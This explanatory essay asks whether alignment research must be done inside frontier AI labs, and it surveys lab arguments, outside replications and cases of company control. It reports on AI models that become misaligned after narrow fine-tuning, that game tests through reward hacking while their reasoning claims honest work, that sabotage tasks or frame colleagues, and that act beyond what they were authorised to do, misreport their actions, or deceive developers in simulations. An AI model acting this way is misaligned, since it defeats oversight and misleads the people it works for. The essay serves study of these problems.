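# The claim that alignment research must be done inside frontier AI labs

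## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have argued

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. It includes training methods, such as having people rate a model's answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. It also includes tests for deception or sabotage, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a neural network. Much of this work comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models at a given time. These are called frontier models, whether or not the public can use them. Since 2023, people at three of these labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have argued that important parts of alignment research need frontier models, and so need an organisation that builds them. Most of what the three labs have published does not go as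 far as the strongest form of the claim, which is that alignment research has to happen inside the labs.

Some alignment researchers work on teams at the labs. Others are academics in university machine learning groups, who publish at conferences and in journals. The rest work at nonprofits or on their own, and many of them post their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers criticise each other's work.

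These settings differ a good deal in what a researcher can do to a model. With API access, a researcher sends inputs through the developer's interface and receives outputs, but cannot see inside the model. That is enough to measure how the model behaves, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. White-box access lets a researcher inspect or retrain the model through its internals, which include its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while handling an input). The researcher can then switch off one component and watch what changes, or train a hidden flaw into the model and see whether a safety test finds it. Some developers also sell limited retraining through the API, in which the customer supplies examples but never sees the weights. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, because its weights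 are free to download, study and modify. The three labs keep the weights of their most capable models private.

### Anthropic: contact with the thing studied

The fullest statement of the argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023. It starts from the view that fast scientific progress is hard without close contact with the object of study. Researchers who rely on theory alone may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic's example is that neural network theorists long assumed networks might fail to learn because they would get stuck in local minima, settings that no small adjustment improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. Meanwhile, the field was surprised by how easily slightly altered inputs fool a trained network, a problem few had looked for.

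This alone does not show that alignment research needs a frontier lab, and Anthropic conceded that small models could conceivably be good enough for experiments. It did not think they were. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones and that models sometimes change suddenly as they grow. It then gave four more specific reasons.

- Many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and without such systems researchers can make little headway on them.
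- Some safety methods work only on large models. The examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.
- The worry is about future models, so researchers need to know how methods and problems change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to produce compelling evidence of it, and that probably takes large models.

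All four are reasons for having access to large models, but they don't show that the researcher must work for the company that trained the model. Anthropic made that further claim in the fifth footnote, where it wrote that "nominal (e.g. API) access" was not enough. It said it had to develop AI systems internally for interpretability, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

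The first half of the footnote is hard to dispute for interpretability research, since an ordinary API does not show activations. The second half does not follow from it, because a developer can give outsiders white-box access. In early 2023, though, a group that wanted to study the internals of a leading model had little prospect of getting one from a competitor, so the practical option was to build its own. The footnote makes most sense as a remark about that situation. Outsiders had also had little access to Anthropic's own work. The company trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and gave safety research priority over public release, so outsiders at the time needed its permission even to prompt the model.

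The last step in the argument is that the institution must be able to work with large models and also put safety first. Besides doing research, it needs the know-how to build the latest findings into real systems quickly. This is separate from the argument about experiments, because it concerns who can use a result once somebody has it.

A good deal of the essay conflicts with the claim that only labs can do alignment research. Anthropic called on a wide range of public and private actors to support safety research. In its most optimistic scenario, where existing methods already largely suffice, it expected the remaining harms to require a large amount of research, done by universities and civil society as well as labs. Modest systems also contributed much to its staff's progress in interpretability. Some of them had found understandable circuits in vision models before the company existed,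 and they later extended the approach to small language models.

Anthropic also planned to use small models to study deception or strategic planning before these became a threat. It intended to train such traits deliberately into models too weak to be dangerous and measure how the tendencies vary with scale. It did not plan to run these experiments on models capable of serious harm. Research on some of the failures that worry the company most should therefore begin with models below the frontier. Larger models still matter for checking whether the trends hold, so the third of its four reasons still applies.

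Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research on large models could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It called this a difficult trade-off and did not claim to have resolved it. A reader can accept all four reasons for studying large models and still reject the decision to found a company that builds them, if they believe that another frontier developer makes the world less safe.

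### OpenAI: research done by the models themselves

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a few months before the company's best-known alignment announcement, briefly claims that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The plan in the later announcement also depended on computing power.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Sutskever and Leike wrote that existing methods depend on people judging what a model does, and that people will not be able to supervise superintelligent systems reliably. They proposed building an automated alignment researcher, an AI system of roughly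 human ability that does alignment research. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of compute to improve the alignment of stronger systems step by step.

To trust the first such system, the team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and would study how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the effort, over four years.

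Leike explained the idea at more length in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. He expected automation to proceed task by task, and thought the large gains would come only once AI did 99% or 99.9% of the work, when the same people might produce a hundred or a thousand times as much. He said AI scales better than human recruits because one only has to buy more chips. The first automated researchers would work on aligning their own successors, not superintelligence itself, and those successors would then take on harder problems.

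A plan of this kind implies that the work would be done inside a frontier lab. No model in 2023 could do a researcher's job, so whoever had one that could would be at the frontier, and running huge numbers of copies takes a lab's data centres. Leike added that the system would not have to compete in the market, so OpenAI could accept a less capable version that it trusted more. Such a model might never be released as a product, in which case outsiders might not get even API access to it.

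Sutskever and Leike left room for outsiders to contribute. They called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and universities have many such experts too. OpenAI said it could use the models available at the time to study many of the problems. It planned to share its results widely, and it counted aligning other companies' models as part of the job. Its definition of success included persuading the wider machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. On AXRP, Leike listed work he hoped other groups would take up, including tests for dangerous capabilities, fair ways to find out what values society wants AI to follow, and mathematical theory about oversight and generalisation.

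OpenAI then paid outsiders to work on the central problem. In December 2023 (the date given in a team member's post, For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*), it opened a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists awards of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for compute and research costs. The topics were much the same as the Superalignment team's own, and included interpretability, AI assistance for human evaluators, and whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor. The students had far fewer resources than the team, with $75,000 each for compute and research costs compared with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured.

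OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 but has since described a similar division of labour more openly. In February 2026 it announced a grant to a fund for independent research that the UK government's AI Security Institute had set up, according to MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argued that frontier labs are in a "unique position" to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute, which independent researchers often find difficult. It added that the labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. The fund covers subjects as far from model training as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI said it supported such work because, if today's dominant methods stop scaling, the field will need ideas that did not grow out of them.

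In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes learning about safety by releasing systems gradually, because it does not expect theory alone to predict every problem. This extends Anthropic's point about direct contact with the systems being studied, from experiments to products in use. This part of the argument still favours companies because, although outsiders can also observe a released product, the developer holds the usage records and decides when to change it.

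### Google DeepMind: getting safety work into Gemini

Google DeepMind's alignment team began working on the company's products comparatively late. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described the team's three long-term bets: helping people supervise AI that knows more than they do, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. A separate team handled safety training for the then-current versions of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

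By the summer of 2026 the team had changed its approach. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that it had historically avoided working on Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. The team now has an area of work called Deep Alignment, whose members look for projects likely to generalise and then work with the Gemini teams to put them into the models and software that Google runs.

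Shah and Farquhar's main reason is that today's models are probably similar enough to the future systems that will substantially speed up AI research. If so, progress in aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over directly. They also think that habits established now may persist in later models, such as a readable chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. And if progress is very fast, near-future versions of Gemini will be doing the AI research themselves, so those are the models to align.

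It is an open question whether the results will carry over. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, had sounded more cautious about a related question seven months earlier. In an interview recorded on December 4, 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he told Rob Wiblin that success in aligning current systems was not much evidence about the problems that first worried him. Those problems arise when models become superhuman and people can no longer follow their arguments. The two views are compatible if systems that speed up research arrive well before systems whose arguments nobody can follow, but then the case for working on Gemini applies only to the next stretch of development.

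Shah also argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that his team had plenty of ideas but found implementing them harder than thinking of them. Gemini is one set of weights running on one serving system, and it has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly, speaking many languages and behaving safely. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something unrelated, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah said his team increasingly needed people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, more than people who would find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

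As an example, Shah and Farquhar report in the later summary that the team helped put probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, into production as a defence against misuse. They call this quite a complex change because it touched many parts of Google's infrastructure. Shah did not say outright that only employees can do such work, but the conclusion is hard to avoid, since someone outside Google cannot alter Gemini's training data or its serving code. Outsiders can offer datasets or monitoring tools, and Shah named outside work that his team had used, but staff still have to test these contributions against all the other requirements and install them.

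This argument is strong on where safety measures take effect but much weaker on where researchers must discover them, because if ideas are plentiful and implementation is scarce, the ideas could come from anywhere. Discovery and implementation overlap, though. Engineers who put a method into production learn things that a laboratory test would miss, and Shah said the job still calls for research judgment, for instance in building good evaluations. The interview setting also calls for some caution in interpreting his remarks. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he was speaking for himself and not for Google, and he called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems technically safe when Wiblin invited him to pitch for recruits.

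### Three separate questions

In their arguments, the labs tend to conflate three questions: whether alignment research needs frontier models, whether it needs more than API access to them, and whether the developer's own employees must do it. If a lab lent the weights of its best model to a university group under contract, for example, the group would have a frontier model and white-box access to it, but none of its members would work for the lab.

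Anthropic has been the most definite about the need for frontier models. It called safety research on them necessary, but reserved some dangerous experiments for small models. OpenAI says that one part of the field needs frontier models and that others do not. The Google DeepMind team has made no general claim, and its results offer some support for both sides. Shah and colleagues describe an attempt to show that language models contain many internal features that merely resemble truth, such as representations of what other people believe. The experiment did not fully succeed, probably because the model was too weak to have those features. In other work, they successfully applied interpretability techniques developed on smaller models to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

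In its footnote, Anthropic asserts that work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning needs access beyond the API. OpenAI has put less weight on this point. It offered outsiders money to study the internals of models, so it presumably expected many of them to use open-weight ones. The Google DeepMind team supported such work directly by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of tools for breaking down the activations of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model. Shah and colleagues judged these models small enough for academics to handle and large enough to show interesting behaviour, and hoped the release would make more ambitious interpretability possible outside the industry.

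The labs claim least about whether alignment researchers must be their employees. Anthropic's footnote comes closest, but it covers only where the company's systems have to be built, not who may study them afterwards. OpenAI calls independent research essential. Shah's account of Gemini gives a good reason why employees must carry out the final stage, when a method goes into a product. But his team often works with outsiders on the earlier stages, and Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of external work that it advised in two years.

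## The case that alignment research can be done outside the labs

In its 2023 footnote, Anthropic said it had to develop AI systems in-house to work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Outsiders then had few ways to do this work on a strong model, but by 2026 they had several. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through its API, and other companies rented out the hardware and software for retraining open-weight models. The outsiders' strongest case is that these options now provide most of what Anthropic said required building a model. The evidence for this is good for fine-tuning and interpretability, but weaker for reinforcement learning.

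### Fine-tuning

The best-known alignment result from outside the labs is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and it began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice and asserting that humans should be enslaved. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), OpenAI's follow-up study, reports that the training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code with flawed answers. Betley and colleagues needed no more access to the model than OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which is the only way outsiders can retrain GPT-4o.

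How often the model misbehaves depends heavily on which questions it is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that still showed the effect. They used open models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in some runs they adjusted only one of a model's weight matrices. According to Wang and colleagues, models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time. Researchers could now produce the effect with little compute, in models whose internals anyone could study. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025)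 recommends these models to other researchers.

Later replications suggest that model size matters, at least for insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the GPT-4o result and then tried 12 open-weight models. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a strong effect at 32 billion parameters within one family of open models, but misalignment rates of about 2% or less at 7 and 14 billion. Turner and colleagues probably got their much higher rate at 14 billion because they trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, which tends to produce more misalignment than insecure code.

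This supports Anthropic's view that large models can behave differently from small ones. It does not show that the research needs a lab, because anyone can download the two large models that were affected.

Paid fine-tuning does limit what outside researchers can see. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned most of the coding task. Stopping early avoided it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. They could show this in open models because they saved copies during training and tested each one. They had no copies of GPT-4o from during training, so they instead reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

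Fine-tuning access was also enough to show that ordinary tests can miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations looked aligned under standard evaluation but misbehaved when the prompt mentioned coding. The more insecure code they had seen, the more often they did so. The pattern was the same in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1.

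### Interpretability

To find out why narrow training has such broad effects, a researcher has to look inside the model. Wang and colleagues could do this with GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI. They first showed that the effect wasn't limited to training on insecure code. It also appeared after training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. They also found it in versions of both models that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests and that outsiders could not have obtained.

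For the internal analysis, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused bad behaviour.

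The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones. The feature could also work as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while tests of the model's behaviour still found no misalignment. Further training on only 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

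An outsider could not have run this analysis on GPT-4o, because it required the model's activations and some of its original training data. But the main finding did not depend on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues note that at about the same time, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied a model similar to Turner's and found a single direction in its activations with much the same effect. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn published *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a close counterpart to the OpenAI study. They compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning and found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and steering misaligned models with single features brought them back to almost normal. They also searched a million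 documents from a public training corpus for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Other researchers can check that step because the corpus is public.

Outsiders can also study a closed model alongside an open one. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion parameters through Tinker, a commercial service for retraining open-weight models. GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 out of 100 to 42 after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. They then had the models answer questionnaires while playing 100 different characters. After the harmful training, the answers were more extreme and less consistent, which suggests the training had damaged the models' ability to play distinct characters.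 They could not examine GPT-4.1's activations, so they looked for an internal cause in the smaller Qwen model and found that its activations for different characters had become less varied.

Labs sometimes help outside researchers by releasing research materials. Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2, which offers sparse autoencoders and related tools for the newer Gemma 3 models. Shah and Farquhar report that their team has moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders after mainly negative results on practical tasks. Wang and colleagues reached a more positive view of the method, and outsiders can now use the released tools to test both views on models they can inspect.

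Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to investigate it. Anthropic's researchers later released a replica of the model and its training data so that others could try their auditing methods on it (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

### Reinforcement learning

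Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce outside a lab, as attempts to repeat an Anthropic study from November 2025 have shown. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, such as by making a program's tests report success without fixing the program. They taught a model about such tricks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other situations, where it engaged in sabotage and cooperated with malicious users.

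The UK's AI Security Institute wanted to study why this happens, but it had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training. It therefore rebuilt the experiment from publicly available components. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes the attempt. The institute used two Olmo models, whose developers publish every stage of training, and two open-weight models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. It wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents and set up programming problems that a model could cheat on in three ways.

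The models generally learned to cheat, although the GPT-OSS models did not when the documents were their only source of information about the tricks. In the Olmo models that learned from the documents, wider misalignment averaged between 6% and 13% across the tests. Much of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. When the institute penalised a model for drifting too far from its starting point, the model often cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, an effect the Anthropic paper had not reported. The institute saw this in only a few runs and did not treat the cause as settled.

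A second attempt found even less misalignment. In 2026, on a fellowship for AI safety researchers, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the tricks for themselves. They reported the results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models still scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil made no difference. The models were capable of emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning them on insecure code did produce it.

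Outsiders could therefore reproduce the procedure and the cheating, but not the consistent misalignment that followed at Anthropic. They cannot tell why. The cause could be something about Claude, Anthropic's coding environments, or the size of the model, since the institute did not have the compute to go far beyond 120 billion parameters. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the synthetic documents may matter, because they could teach a model to see cheating as part of a bad character. But both Anthropic and the institute saw some misalignment without those documents.

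Researchers with full access to a company's models do not always find what Anthropic found, either. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks during reinforcement learning at OpenAI. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, although it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks than a version that had not learned to cheat. Their tests differed from Anthropic's, so the two results do not directly conflict. Still, Anthropic's finding may not apply to every company's training, and the outside replications helped test how far it extends.

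| Study | Models | Access needed | Did others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o and open models | Paid fine-tuning and open weights | Yes in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models |
| Turner and colleagues | Open models from 0.5 billion parameters | Open weights | Yes, with the same data in two Qwen models |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and o3-mini | Internals, training data and unreleased versions | Yes for the persona features, in four open-weight models |
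| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments | Yes for the cheating, but only partly for the wider misalignment |

### Faster research with unreleased models

The labs' best reply is that their staff can use models nobody else has. A stronger model can speed up almost any research, including projects an outsider could in principle do alone. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, lists this among the benefits of the job. *How useful is the information you get* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treats this access as a separate advantage from what staff learn about their company's unpublished work. It adds that knowing things two months early would be worth much more if AI sped up research.

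Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as it speeds up the rest of AI development. He told Wiblin that practical alignment research closely resembles the work of making models more capable, so the same AI system should be able to help with both if the company is willing to spend the compute. He thinks the two still differ a lot but will become more alike. If he is right, the lab with the best automated researcher could do much more alignment research than anyone outside, which is what OpenAI planned for in 2023.

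Nobody knows how large the advantage of working inside a lab is. One guess among safety researchers is that staff at a responsible lab are 3 to 100 times as productive as outsiders at reducing the risks from that lab's own models. The guess isn't based on measurement. It assumes that staff benefit from having better models, but also from knowing which safety methods their company already uses, seeing unpublished results, having more compute and being able to get permission to put a method into practice. The guess is little help in judging research that any lab could use.

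Outside teams had mixed experiences with automation in 2026. Arcadia Impact's alignment team built software that let AI agents carry out parts of its research. The team reported in *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) that the software did not make its researchers usefully faster, though it did provide examples of how automated research goes wrong. By contrast, Golechha and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.6 with running most of their experiments and writing most of their code. Anthropic sold that model to the public, so outsiders also benefit from automation once a model is released.

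Neither team compared a released model with an unreleased one, and the labs' argument depends on that comparison. Outsiders lose little if a lab's internal models are only a few weeks ahead of the ones it sells, but they could fall far behind if the gap grows to a year while AI is doing much of the research. A lab could close the gap by letting outside researchers use its new models early, and ordinary API access would be enough for most of that.

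### Which work depends on access

Conceptual and theoretical work depends least on access. Shah told Wiblin that the outside research most useful to his team had probably been Redwood's, and he singled out its conceptual work. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that most promising research agendas began outside the labs, which adopted them once they had shown promise. Some later became joint projects. According to a commenter on that post, a well-known Anthropic study, in which a model tried to keep training from changing its values, started at Redwood.

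Researchers who study how training changes a model's behaviour need a model they can retrain. Paid fine-tuning and large open-weight models are enough for much of this work, although reinforcement learning on the largest models costs more than most outsiders can afford. Open-weight models are also enough for interpretability, as long as the question is about language models in general.

Outsiders cannot, on their own, answer questions about a company's private model or training process. Experiments on Olmo can show that reward hacking sometimes leads to wider misalignment, but they cannot show whether Anthropic's training has done this to the next version of Claude. To find out, someone has to examine that model and the environments Anthropic trained it in. An outside assessor could do that, but only with Anthropic's permission.

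## The case that company control weakens safety research

Companies also decide how much computing power their safety teams get, whether the teams' findings can delay a release, and what the teams may publish. Anthropic's 2023 argument depends on an institution that continues to put safety first, and critics say a company may not do so. They also say that research done inside a company may escape the scrutiny that would catch its mistakes.

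### What became of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team, the best-documented test of whether a company keeps safety first, lasted about ten months. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned a couple of days later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

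Leike publicly explained his resignation, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research was getting harder.

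Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When it asked for more chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Nobody had defined the promise precisely. One source said the team never learned whether it would get an equal share each year, or only 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it could hardly keep it once the team was gone. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's actual share was 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

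OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources, who were anonymous, disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for its share, and he never returned to work after the company rehired Altman.

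Compute is one of the main reasons OpenAI gives for doing alignment research inside a frontier lab. Yet OpenAI's own Superalignment team, which had been publicly pledged compute, was short of it, and this held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also reports that some lab employees say they have little more access to models than academics do. Working at a lab therefore does not guarantee the compute or model access that the labs' argument relies on.

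OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not be cloistered, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Google DeepMind's team later made a similar move towards Gemini. There is a reasonable case for such moves, since researchers who work near a product can change it. But OpenAI also gave up a group that worked only on a problem no current product posed, and Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

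More safety staff left OpenAI that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told the magazine that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained.

### Whether safety work speeds up dangerous systems

Some critics think safety research at the labs does harm however well the companies fund it. Remmelt Ellen, who wants society to restrict the AI companies, makes this case in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on a dangerous capability can give other people the idea of building it. Ellen also thinks safety staff cannot catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain models that other engineers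 keep making more complex and connecting to more of the outside world. The presence of safety staff helps the company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, and managers can order them to work on something else if competition gets tougher.

Critics often cite training models on human ratings, which alignment researchers helped develop and which made chatbots much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the method makes money, but still counted it as safety research because Constitutional AI and other later techniques depended on it. It added that developers might invest more in safety if alignment made their models more valuable. The method helped both safety research and sales, so the disagreement is about which effect is larger. To settle it, we would need to know how fast the labs would have moved without their safety teams.

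An adviser at 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that a lab job, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some people. A commenter argued that if worried researchers refuse these jobs, less worried ones will take them. The commenter also thought that people in an organisation tend to adopt shared beliefs, so a company whose staff keep hearing persuasive warnings will become more careful. Ellen answered that people should not treat this only as an individual decision. If career advisers stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, a whole community might see the need to restrict the work.

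Other opponents of lab work say that the most reckless company sets the pace, and that the safety-minded staff who left OpenAI had already tried to persuade the company from within. The Superalignment episode supports the second claim. It is weaker evidence about whether safety staff can stop a particular model, which they apparently did in September 2026.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, for use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite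 Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond its task without checking back for directions. Jain said the company wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release.

A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests.

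Cancelling the release had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the cancellation came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The decision is hard to explain if alignment tests have no influence on the company's plans.

The decision is a weaker answer to Ellen. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the failings that had stopped the release. The tests may make the next product safer, but they also help OpenAI develop it. The cancellation also did not mean that the model already on sale was safe. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. The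 model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that no private company should be making this decision. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a competitor might use the delay to get ahead. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. That would change who acts on the results of alignment tests, but the labs' staff could still develop the tests.

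### How lab research reaches the public

Labs publish much of their safety research themselves, in blog posts and in preprints, which are papers posted online before independent experts review them. With a new model, a company often publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Some papers later go to academic conferences, and some findings appear on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Much of this is normal in machine learning. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

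Companies and universities differ in who can stop a paper from being published. According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned to commercial products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its rigour. This affected which projects people started, he said, because they did not want to spend time on work they might be unable to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

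Not everyone had this experience. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected this would be harder now.

The Financial Times reported similar changes at Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back work that showed Google's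 models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

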